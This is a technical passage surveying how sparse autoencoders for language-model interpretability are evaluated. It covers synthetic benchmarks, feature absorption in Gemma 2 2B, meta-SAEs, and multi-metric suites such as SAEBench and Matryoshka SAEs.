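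An SAE could do well on this test without separating the three attributes, by having one latent for every combination of them. Swapping one latent for another could then change any attribute, but would also overwrite the other two. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The third test measured interpretability. The researchers used F1 scores to match latents to attribute values or combinations of values, then checked whether the matched latents had the expected effects on the model.

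### Two versions of the result

In the 2024 preprint, edits with the supervised dictionary agreed with the real substitution more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task approximated the activations somewhat less well. Edits with them could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that the model should predict, but required changing more latents. Edits with SAEs trained on general web text often required changing 32 or more latents. Although the decoder directions of these SAEs were supposed to be the model's own, the edits controlled the model only about as well as edits with SAEs trained on the task's sentences with decoder directions fixed at random.

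Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in their ICLR version. They added Gated and TopK SAEs and chose the SAEs used for control more carefully. Each edit removed one latent and added one, as with the supervised dictionary. Ordinary SAEs were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but Gated SAEs were competitive with it, and TopK SAEs were even more so.

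This is evidence for the frontier as a measure of quality, since Gated and TopK SAEs first drew attention for their better sparse reconstruction. But the TopK SAEs in this test had exactly three active latents, the same number as the supervised dictionary. A researcher who didn't already know that number could not have chosen k this way. If an SAE's L0 has to match the number of active features, as the toy models suggest, this choice of k may explain some of the improvement.

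The successful SAEs were also trained only on sentences from the task. Makelov and colleagues tried a second task on a small language model trained on children's stories, using TopK SAEs trained on the same general stories. People usually want to evaluate SAEs trained on general data like this. The prompts described a child who loved a kind of animal and a sport, and the researchers tried to change one without the other. Changing up to eight latents did not match the effect of the supervised dictionary.

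### Occlusion and over-splitting

The supervised dictionary also revealed two faults in SAEs trained on the task. Makelov's team called the first one occlusion. One attention head uses both names to determine where in the sentence to attend, and removing either name from its activations affects the model's answer about equally. The vectors for the name that appears once are slightly longer than those for the repeated name. Across 16 combinations of SAE width and sparsity penalty, the SAEs had a reasonably accurate latent (F1 of at least 0.5) for up to 85% of names in the role that appears once, but for no more than 10% of names in the repeated role.

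To test whether length was the cause, the researchers subtracted part of the longer vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more of the repeated names the SAEs found. Squared error gives more weight to longer vectors, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss a shorter vector that matters just as much to the model's answer.

The second fault was over-splitting. The order of the names has only two possible values, so two latents could represent it, but the SAEs used ten or more. Each fired on a small set of sentences with no evident shared meaning. SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different data found similar sets more often than chance would predict, so this was not just noise in training.

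A toy model suggests that the training loss is partly responsible. Its data formed two round clusters, so the ideal SAE would have one latent for each. The researchers showed that an SAE with enough suitably chosen random latents had a lower loss than this ideal SAE, regardless of the L1 penalty's strength or the amount of data. The extra latents presumably help by reconstructing some of the random variation within each cluster. Unlike a "blue square" latent, which at least corresponds to a combination of features, they don't correspond to anything a researcher would want to find.

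Makelov and colleagues are not certain that over-splitting is a failure, because the sparsest description of what the model is doing may not include the order of the names. They warn that the test could therefore judge an autoencoder by the wrong standard. Their supervised dictionary is a guess about how the model represents the task, and although it passed demanding tests, a quite different dictionary might pass them too. Making such a guess also takes a lot of work. The sentences came from three templates, and the researchers could rely on an unusually thorough earlier study of this one ability. Few properties of ordinary text are as easy to label as those in the templates, although a word's first letter is one.

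### Sixteen thousand synthetic features

Researchers know the true features of synthetic data because they choose them. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in 2026, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most common features occur on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees of parents and children, in which siblings never occur together. For example, an animal may be a dog or a bird, but not both. The features also have weak random correlations.

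The benchmark's standard SAE is deliberately too narrow, with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes, so the researchers could train five of each design at each L0.

They measured recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs each of the L latents with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and MCC is the average:

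$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\lvert\cos(\mathbf{d}_j,\mathbf{g}_{m(j)})\rvert$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a latent's decoder direction and $\mathbf{g}_{m(j)}$ is the direction of the feature paired with it. The F1 score instead measures how well each latent detects when the feature closest to it in direction is active, averaged over the latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) later used the same two scores to check other metrics.

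Ranking the main designs by reconstruction gave nearly the opposite order to ranking them by recovery:

| Design | Variance explained | MCC and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | Highest | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Highest |

The main exception was at very low L0, where many Matryoshka latents almost stopped firing and the design did less well. Reconstruction was still somewhat useful as a guide. In a variant with deeper feature hierarchies, ordinary L1 SAEs did badly on every measure, including reconstruction.

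A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts what that latent explains, and repeats the process on the remainder. This encoder is more powerful than the usual one, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it improved reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between features, without finding the features themselves. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and every other design explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, while its MCC and F1 fell. Choosing the design with the best reconstruction would have meant choosing one of the worst at recovering the features. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, on a much larger scale than in the toy models.

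Stronger correlations between features had a similar but smaller effect. They raised the variance explained by most designs and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if the latents were mixing correlated features.

### When the synthetic score becomes the target

Even Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974. A simple weighted sum could therefore recover information that the SAEs missed. The best MCC was 0.78, which fell short of 1 partly because of the SAE's width. Chanin (2026), in *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature activations, and its MCC was only about 0.87.

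The same post describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to try to raise the scores. The model proposed and ran experiments in a loop, with occasional hints, and raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change, adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, let the encoder refine its first estimate of which latents should be active. With more than three rounds of refinement, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well.

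On language models, this encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked on the synthetic data, and gentler settings gave no clear improvement. Chanin suspects that many of the gains are specific to this one synthetic model. Scores based on known features are therefore also subject to Goodhart's law, because they are only a proxy for what researchers want, which is an SAE that works on a language model.

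The designs can also rank differently on other synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a second version of its test with 3,200 features, some far more common than others. All four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. These results support SynthSAEBench's finding that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery, but not its finding that Matryoshka is the best design.

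The two datasets differ in ways that could explain this. The 3,200 features lack the hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle. They also share only 100 dimensions, so two random directions typically overlap almost three times as much as in SynthSAEBench. Even within SynthSAEBench, ordinary L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied a lot. Nobody knows which of these settings is closest to a language model.

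Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, a lower bound because every feature in it is a single direction, as SAEs assume. A design that fails there, they argue, is unlikely to work on a real model, where some features may not be single directions. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the synthetic data are no harder in other respects. The researchers estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. In a trained network, features that often occur together might also be further apart than the benchmark's nearly random directions. A design could therefore fail on SynthSAEBench because of interference that is less severe in a language model.

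## Absorbed and composite latents in language models

Toy models show that a sparsity objective can reward absorption, but they don't show that absorption happens in a language model. To look for it there, Chanin and colleagues needed a property that the model certainly represents and that they could label without error, so they chose the first letter of a word. Their paper, *A is for Absorption*, came out in September 2024 and was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025.

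### Why first letters make a good test

A short program can read a token's first letter from its spelling, so Chanin and colleagues had correct labels for every token in the vocabulary. They did not have to judge borderline cases, as they would have for sentiment or topic. Such labels are most useful for finding tokens on which a latent should activate but does not, because those tokens do not appear among the latent's strongest examples.

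Spelling also provides a ready-made hierarchy of parent and child features. Gemma 2 2B accurately names the first letter of both short and long tokens, although it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer.

The team gave the model a few worked examples followed by a new word and the phrase "has the first letter:". They took the residual stream activation at the new word and trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 26 letters, holding out 20% of the tokens for testing. They ran the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same activations. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly closer than the rest, and choosing with a one-latent sparse probe instead gave nearly identical results.

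No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. At low L0, the latents rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones, while at high L0 they missed few right words but fired on many wrong ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in later layers. These values are well below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later recommended for layer 12. But the team warned against treating their values as the best L0, because the optimum varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

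### The latent that misses "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085 fires instead. It also fires on "SHORT" and other variants of the word, so anyone reading its examples would label it "short" and have no reason to connect it with spelling.

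The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually fires, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the activation as latent 6510 usually does.

The team used two ablation experiments to check whether the model relies on this. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's answer. They then zeroed one latent at a time on "short" and measured how far the model's logit (raw score) for S fell relative to the average for the other 25 letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Because logits are logarithmic, a drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter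 by a factor of about 400.

That alone does not show absorption, because the model might be working out the letter from the word's identity. The team therefore removed the S component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, so that setting the latent to zero took away everything except that component. This had no noticeable effect on the spelling, even though the S component makes up only 1.4% of the direction's squared length (a cosine similarity of 0.12).

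The model seems to use a direction that "short" shares with other words starting with S, and this SAE has merged that direction into its latent for "short". If a later layer had instead derived the letter from the word's identity, removing that 98.6% should have done damage.

### The absorption rate

Some divisions of a concept are harmless. In an SAE on layer 0, one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase L and another to tokens starting with a capital L. A probe that uses both has an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that uses one, and an analyst can easily find and label the pair. The team therefore designed their measure of absorption to allow for ordinary splitting. For each letter, it works as follows:

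1. Find the main latents by adding latents to a sparse probe for as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Find the tokens on which all the main latents are silent but the full probe is right, and take a random 200 if there are more.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each latent would hurt the model's ability to name the letter, using a gradient-based approximation to ablation.
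4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of the letter's tokens that the full probe gets right}}$$

For example, if the probe recognizes 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 200 of them, and 50 of those pass the test, the absorption rate is 5%.

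The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting cases. They say that any value from 0.01 to 0.05 would work for the F1 threshold, and any value from 0.5 to 3.0 for the ablation effect. The ablation requirement makes the test demanding. The cosine threshold is lenient, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. It is there mainly to avoid running compute-heavy ablations on irrelevant latents.

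Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including L1 SAEs trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate increased with width and decreased with L0. It varied a lot from letter to letter and showed no obvious pattern by layer.

Wider SAEs can look better on the frontier plot even though they tend to have more absorption. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues list an SAE with 16,384 latents, an L0 of 43.4 and a squared error of 1.72. The SAE with 32,768 latents has a lower L0 (41.5) and a lower error (1.59), so a researcher going by these numbers would choose it. Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes the latents fire on more wrong words, so neither a low nor a high L0 solves the problem.

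Chanin's team think their absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out cases in which two or more latents share the absorbed direction, and cases of partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also works only up to layer 17, because by about layer 18 the model's attention heads have copied the letter from the word's position to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the word has little effect. A later version of the metric in SAEBench measures each latent's contribution to the probe directly. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this makes the metric more consistent across layers.

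### Stitching two SAEs together

Composite latents raise the question of whether latents are the right units for describing a model. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness with stitching, a method Bussmann and Leask introduced in 2024 in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

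Leask's team trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of terms from its latents, so one can add a latent's term from a wide SAE to the reconstruction of a narrower one. If the error falls, the latent contains information that the narrow SAE lacked, and the team call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

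Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents with a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the narrow SAE. Bussmann and Leask checked this rule by adding each latent from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768:

| Class under the rule | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
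| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The rule and the direct test agreed on about 80% of latents. Most of the disagreements were over latents that were redundant under the rule but still lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. But the 628 novel latents are good evidence that the narrow SAE was incomplete. For example, one of them fires on "make sure", while the most similar latent in the narrow SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. Adding all 657 latents in the novel class lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs.

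Replacing latents in the narrow SAE with their reconstruction counterparts almost always lowered L0, though most swaps raised the reconstruction error when made one at a time. Widening an SAE thus adds new information and also describes old information more sparsely, and either could improve the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. Some reconstruction latents were similar to several narrow latents at once, as one would expect of composites. Leask's team found the same two classes of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, using a lower threshold of 0.4.

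Bussmann and Leask also built hybrid SAEs by collecting novel latents from successively wider SAEs and retraining the decoder. A hybrid with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. The hybrid's latents kept their original encoder directions, so each one should still fire on the same text and be about as easy to interpret, despite the much higher L0. Bussmann and Leask said they were unsure whether a low L0 was worth pursuing for its own sake or only as a proxy for interpretability.

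### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask's team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE treats each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE as a data point and tries to rebuild it from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier blog post on the method, gives the decomposition of a latent that fires on references to Einstein:

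| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Absorption would explain the last component, since a latent that has absorbed "starts with E" must add that direction to the reconstruction. Likewise, one of the meta-latents for "rugby" responds to words starting with R. Confirming absorption in these cases would require an ablation like the one Chanin's team ran on "short".

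Meta-SAEs can also show what changes when a latent splits. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, one latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. The SAE with 49,152 latents had seven narrower latents instead. One of these, for "talk" at the start of a sentence, combined the original meta-latent with another for imperative verbs.

To test the decompositions, Leask's team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, and "German" and "scientist" would be enough to identify an Einstein latent even if the decomposition were only roughly right.

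The blog post also reported edits to GPT-2's factual associations with Tokyo. Replacing the whole "Tokyo" latent with the "Paris" latent changed the city's country, language, continent and currency together. Removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding one of Paris's shifted the model's predictions toward French and the euro while keeping Tokyo in Japan and Asia. The researchers found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. They tested only a few cities and could not change many combinations of attributes. They considered one edit unsatisfying because it moved Tokyo to France using a meta-latent for words containing "-us".

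It is less clear that the meta-latents are the real components. They explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. One commenter on the post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE might decompose even an ideal SAE. For example, if a model had an indivisible feature for each scientist but gave these features similar directions, a meta-SAE could still find a "scientist" component. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no such structure, but was unsure whether such an SAE was possible or even desirable. The researchers do not claim to have found the true atoms of the model's computation.

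The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. When Leask's team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a narrow SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. This suggests that a wide SAE's latents are at least roughly combinations of a narrow SAE's latents, regardless of which set is more fundamental.

The evidence on uniqueness is mixed. When Leask's team compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close counterpart. But the team compared decoder directions, which can be right even when a latent has absorbed exceptions, so two SAEs could match closely and still miss different words. The research group EleutherAI compared SAEs trained from different random starting points and suggests that different patterns of absorption may have similar losses and so lead to different dictionaries, though this may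 depend on the SAE's design.

Leask's team conclude that no single width gives a complete dictionary of atomic units, and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. Their tests show that reconstruction is little help in choosing one. From the narrowest GPT-2 SAE to the widest, squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 while L0 stayed between 35 and 44, but the accuracy of one-latent probes did not vary consistently with width across eight datasets. The wider SAEs generally did worse on a test of removing one concept without affecting others.

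### Do latents fire on similar text?

Chanin's team needed labels to count missed cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that works without labels. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to text known to activate it. Absorption is one possible cause of low sensitivity.

For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar new ones. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate the latent. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, because automated descriptions were sometimes too general, and text based on them was less likely to activate the latent.

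In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of the latents tested had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

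A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable passages. To check, the researchers had people rate passages without knowing their source. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

Sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. They also found it in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends match those Chanin's team found for absorption.

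Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had too few examples or often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This weakens the comparison between widths, because it removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The averages for the widest SAEs therefore describe only about a fifth of their latents.

Wider SAEs may also have latents for finer distinctions. If a latent responds to "the" only in physics texts, and its 15 examples don't make this obvious, GPT-4.1-mini might write passages about chemistry. The latent's score would then fall even though it correctly stayed inactive on those passages. Human raters given similar examples could miss the distinction too.

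### Defect or choice of granularity?

Absorption may also be a problem with the label rather than the latent. Wu, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked why absorption should be considered pathological. If a latent fires on words that start with E except "elephant", the mistake may be in labeling it "starts with E".

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this defense. It treats absorption as ordinary feature splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". The latents for "short" and for other S words divide the S words just as the latents for lowercase and capital L divide the L words. According to the paper's theory, separate latents for a parent and child are unstable unless their directions align perfectly, while latents for categories that never overlap can be stable.

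This explains why SAEs learn such categories, but a code can achieve a low training loss without being faithful to the model. *HiPACE* calls absorption a failure mode, even though it derives the conditions under which absorption gives the lowest training loss. *Tree SAE* (2026) also treats it as a defect, giving the example of a latent for female names that doesn't fire on "Lily". The ablations suggest that the model uses the same S direction for "short" as for other S words, so the SAE separates "short" from those words when the model does not.

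The boundaries between latents may also depend on the training text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found that its conditions for pairs of latents held on text similar to the training data but failed on French, German and computer code. The failures were often hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired whenever a certain grammatical latent did, so categories that were efficient for English were no longer separate.

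Composite latents are easier to defend than absorbed ones. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* compares different levels of description to atoms and molecules, or cells and organisms, each useful for different purposes. Someone studying how a model answers questions about Einstein may be better off with one latent for him than with six for his attributes. If that latent fires on every mention of him, it misleads only people who assume it is indivisible.

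Unexplained gaps do more harm, because an analyst can no longer infer that a concept is absent when its latent doesn't fire. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit. Using it to count mentions of US cities would bias the result, possibly by a lot, because absorbing a common city reduces activation more than absorbing a rare one.

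Gaps also make it harder to trace or change what a model does. Someone investigating how the model spells "short" could easily overlook latent 1085, because its label has nothing to do with letters. Chanin's team tried to make the model name a different first letter by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. The edits worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off an already inactive latent changes nothing.

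The analyst could avoid these mistakes with a corrected label such as "starts with S, except 'short' and certain other words". But writing that label requires a full list of the exceptions, and Chanin's team could look for them only because they already had a probe and the correct answer for every token.

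## Benchmarks that score autoencoders on several tasks

First letters are a narrow kind of concept, and an SAE that handles them badly might still be useful for something else. Researchers therefore began scoring each SAE on several tests, using concepts that people can label, such as professions, languages and countries.

### Probes, explanations and side effects

Gao and colleagues scored SAEs on several measures in June 2024, in the same paper that compared TopK SAEs with earlier designs. They wrote that the point of an SAE is to find features useful for applications, which a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction does not guarantee. They measured the model's loss, how well latents matched known concepts, how well simple explanations fitted the latents, and how focused the latents' effects were.

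On the 61 one-latent probing tasks that Gao's team used, TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single entries of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the scores improved throughout training, although training used no labels. The team warned that the measure was noisy even with 61 tasks.

Explanations are harder to score because a description can be far too broad and still score well. Suppose a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and someone describes it as firing on "stop". The description has perfect recall, since it covers every case in which the latent fires, but poor precision, since it also covers many cases in which the latent doesn't fire. An earlier automated scoring method had rated this description highly. Gao's team instead used a program that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns. It takes a passage that activates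 the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. The patterns' recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs of the same width and similar L0, and their precision was only slightly lower. However, the program can capture only very simple patterns.

To measure how focused a latent's effects are, the researchers set it to zero and recorded the change in the model's raw score for every token in the vocabulary, over 16 positions in the text. If **v** is the list of these changes, the effective number of scores affected is

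$$\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

For example, if 50 scores change by the same amount and the rest stay the same, the result is 50. By this measure, removing a latent in GPT-2 small affected 10 to 14% of the scores, while removing a single entry of the residual stream affected 60%.

Wider dictionaries generally did better on all three tests, but raising L0, the number of active latents, had mixed results. The token patterns fitted worse, while effects became more focused and probing improved up to a point.

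### A profession classifier that has learned gender

An SAE could do well on these tests and still mix concepts that usually occur together. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, depends on the SAE separating such concepts. A person looks at the latents that a biased classifier relies on, decides which are irrelevant to its task, and sets those to zero. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), Karvonen and three colleagues turned this procedure into an automatic score called spurious correlation removal (SCR).

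In one test, a linear classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using a language model's activations on short biographies. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. It then makes mistakes on a balanced test set, which also has female professors and male nurses.

The researchers then train a second probe to predict gender alone, find the latents that contribute most to it, and set a fixed number of them to zero. They keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place throughout. The score is

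$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy at naming the profession on the balanced set, before and after the latents are removed, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these were 65%, 80% and 95%, the score would be 0.5. An SAE with separate latents for gender can score close to 1. If its latents represent "female nurse" and "male professor", removing them also removes information about the profession, so accuracy rises less or falls.

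SCR leaves out SHIFT's human judge, which could matter if the automatic choice of latents were poor. The 2024 paper checked this by having a language model filter the chosen latents for interpretability. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81, so the judge seems to make little difference to how SAEs compare.

SCR requires data with two correlated labels. A related score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), works on any dataset with several classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researchers train a probe for each profession, remove the latents most relevant to one profession, and measure how much each probe's accuracy drops. TPP is the average drop for the targeted profession minus the average drop for the others. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and each other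 probe's accuracy by two points, the result for dentists is 0.28.

Scores depend heavily on how many latents are removed. For a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a TPP of 0.01 with two latents removed, 0.14 with 50 and 0.40 with 500. Much of the information the probes use is therefore spread over far more latents than a person could easily inspect. The paper also questions how well SCR and TPP track quality.

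### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL, a test by Huang and colleagues, uses facts instead of classifiers. A language model can complete both "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak the language". If an autoencoder has separate latents for the country and the language, it should be possible to change one answer without changing the other.

To test whether an SAE separates a city's country from its language, researchers run it on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". They train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, decode the edited latents, and insert the result into the model at the "Paris" token. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The "cause" score is the share of intended changes that succeed, the "isolation" score is the share of other facts that stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two.

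A RAVEL score averages cause and isolation, so an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5 (0 for cause, 1 for isolation), as would one that turned Paris into Tokyo completely (1 for cause, 0 for isolation). Only the part of a score above 0.5 is evidence that the SAE separates facts.

### The eight metrics of SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues brought these tests together with several others in SAEBench. They released a beta version on December 10, 2024, and a revised version with a paper in March 2025, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that year. The revised version has eight metrics:

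| Metric | Test | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the model on reconstructed activations | The reconstruction keeps what the model needs |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent and predict where it fires | The latent is easy to describe |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts using one, two or five latents | A known concept has its own latent |
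| Absorption | Look for gaps in first-letter latents | General latents fire on all their cases |
| SCR | Remove gender from a profession classifier | Correlated concepts have separate latents |
| TPP | Remove one class's latents and test every class | Different classes use different latents |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate | Facts can change independently |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to dangerous biology | Knowledge can go without side effects |

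Running all eight evaluations on one SAE takes a little under two hours on a consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup that can be reused for later SAEs.

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini describes each of 1,000 latents and then judges which of 14 passages activate it. Ten are random, and the other four are drawn from passages that activate the latent. If the score is plain accuracy, a judge that always answered "no" would get about 71%, so even a fairly high score can be weak evidence that the latents are interpretable.

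Sparse probing uses 35 classification tasks. For one Gemma Scope SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an average accuracy of 0.76 with one latent, 0.88 with five and 0.96 with all latents. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.65 for the best single entry of the residual stream at that layer. The SAE's latents together clearly contain the information needed for these tasks, but a single latent usually holds only part of it.

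Unlike the original absorption rate, SAEBench's version also counts partial absorption. It measures the share of the first-letter direction in the reconstruction that comes from latents other than the main ones. In the toy model of partial absorption, the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of the parent's strength and the child's latent supplied the rest, so the score would be about 0.78.

For the unlearning test, researchers find latents that fire often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents fires, they replace its activation with a large negative value. They try several settings, discard any that push accuracy on unrelated subjects such as geography below 99%, and report the largest drop in accuracy on the biology questions among the rest. The Gemma Scope SAE scored only 0.08. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough to be tested on only one of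 the existing unlearning datasets, so this is one of the narrower metrics.

SCR and TPP set latents to zero, while the unlearning test and RAVEL steer latents or replace their values. Karvonen's team argues that zeroing is the stricter test of whether a few latents hold a whole concept. Steering some of the latents involved can change the model's behavior, but zeroing removes a concept completely only if researchers have found every latent that represents it.

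### Nested dictionaries

One design in the comparison, the Matryoshka SAE, takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 latents, and the others of the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, so the loss adds up the errors at every size m:

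$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{m}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. A small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent completes the loss.

The parent and child features from the absorption example show why this helps. Suppose the parent's latent is in a small dictionary and the child's latent is only in the full one. When both features are present, with perpendicular directions and strength 1, the two possible codes compare as follows:

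| | Separate latents | Child's latent absorbs the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, small dictionary | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations, small dictionary | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of activations, full dictionary | 2 | 1.41 |

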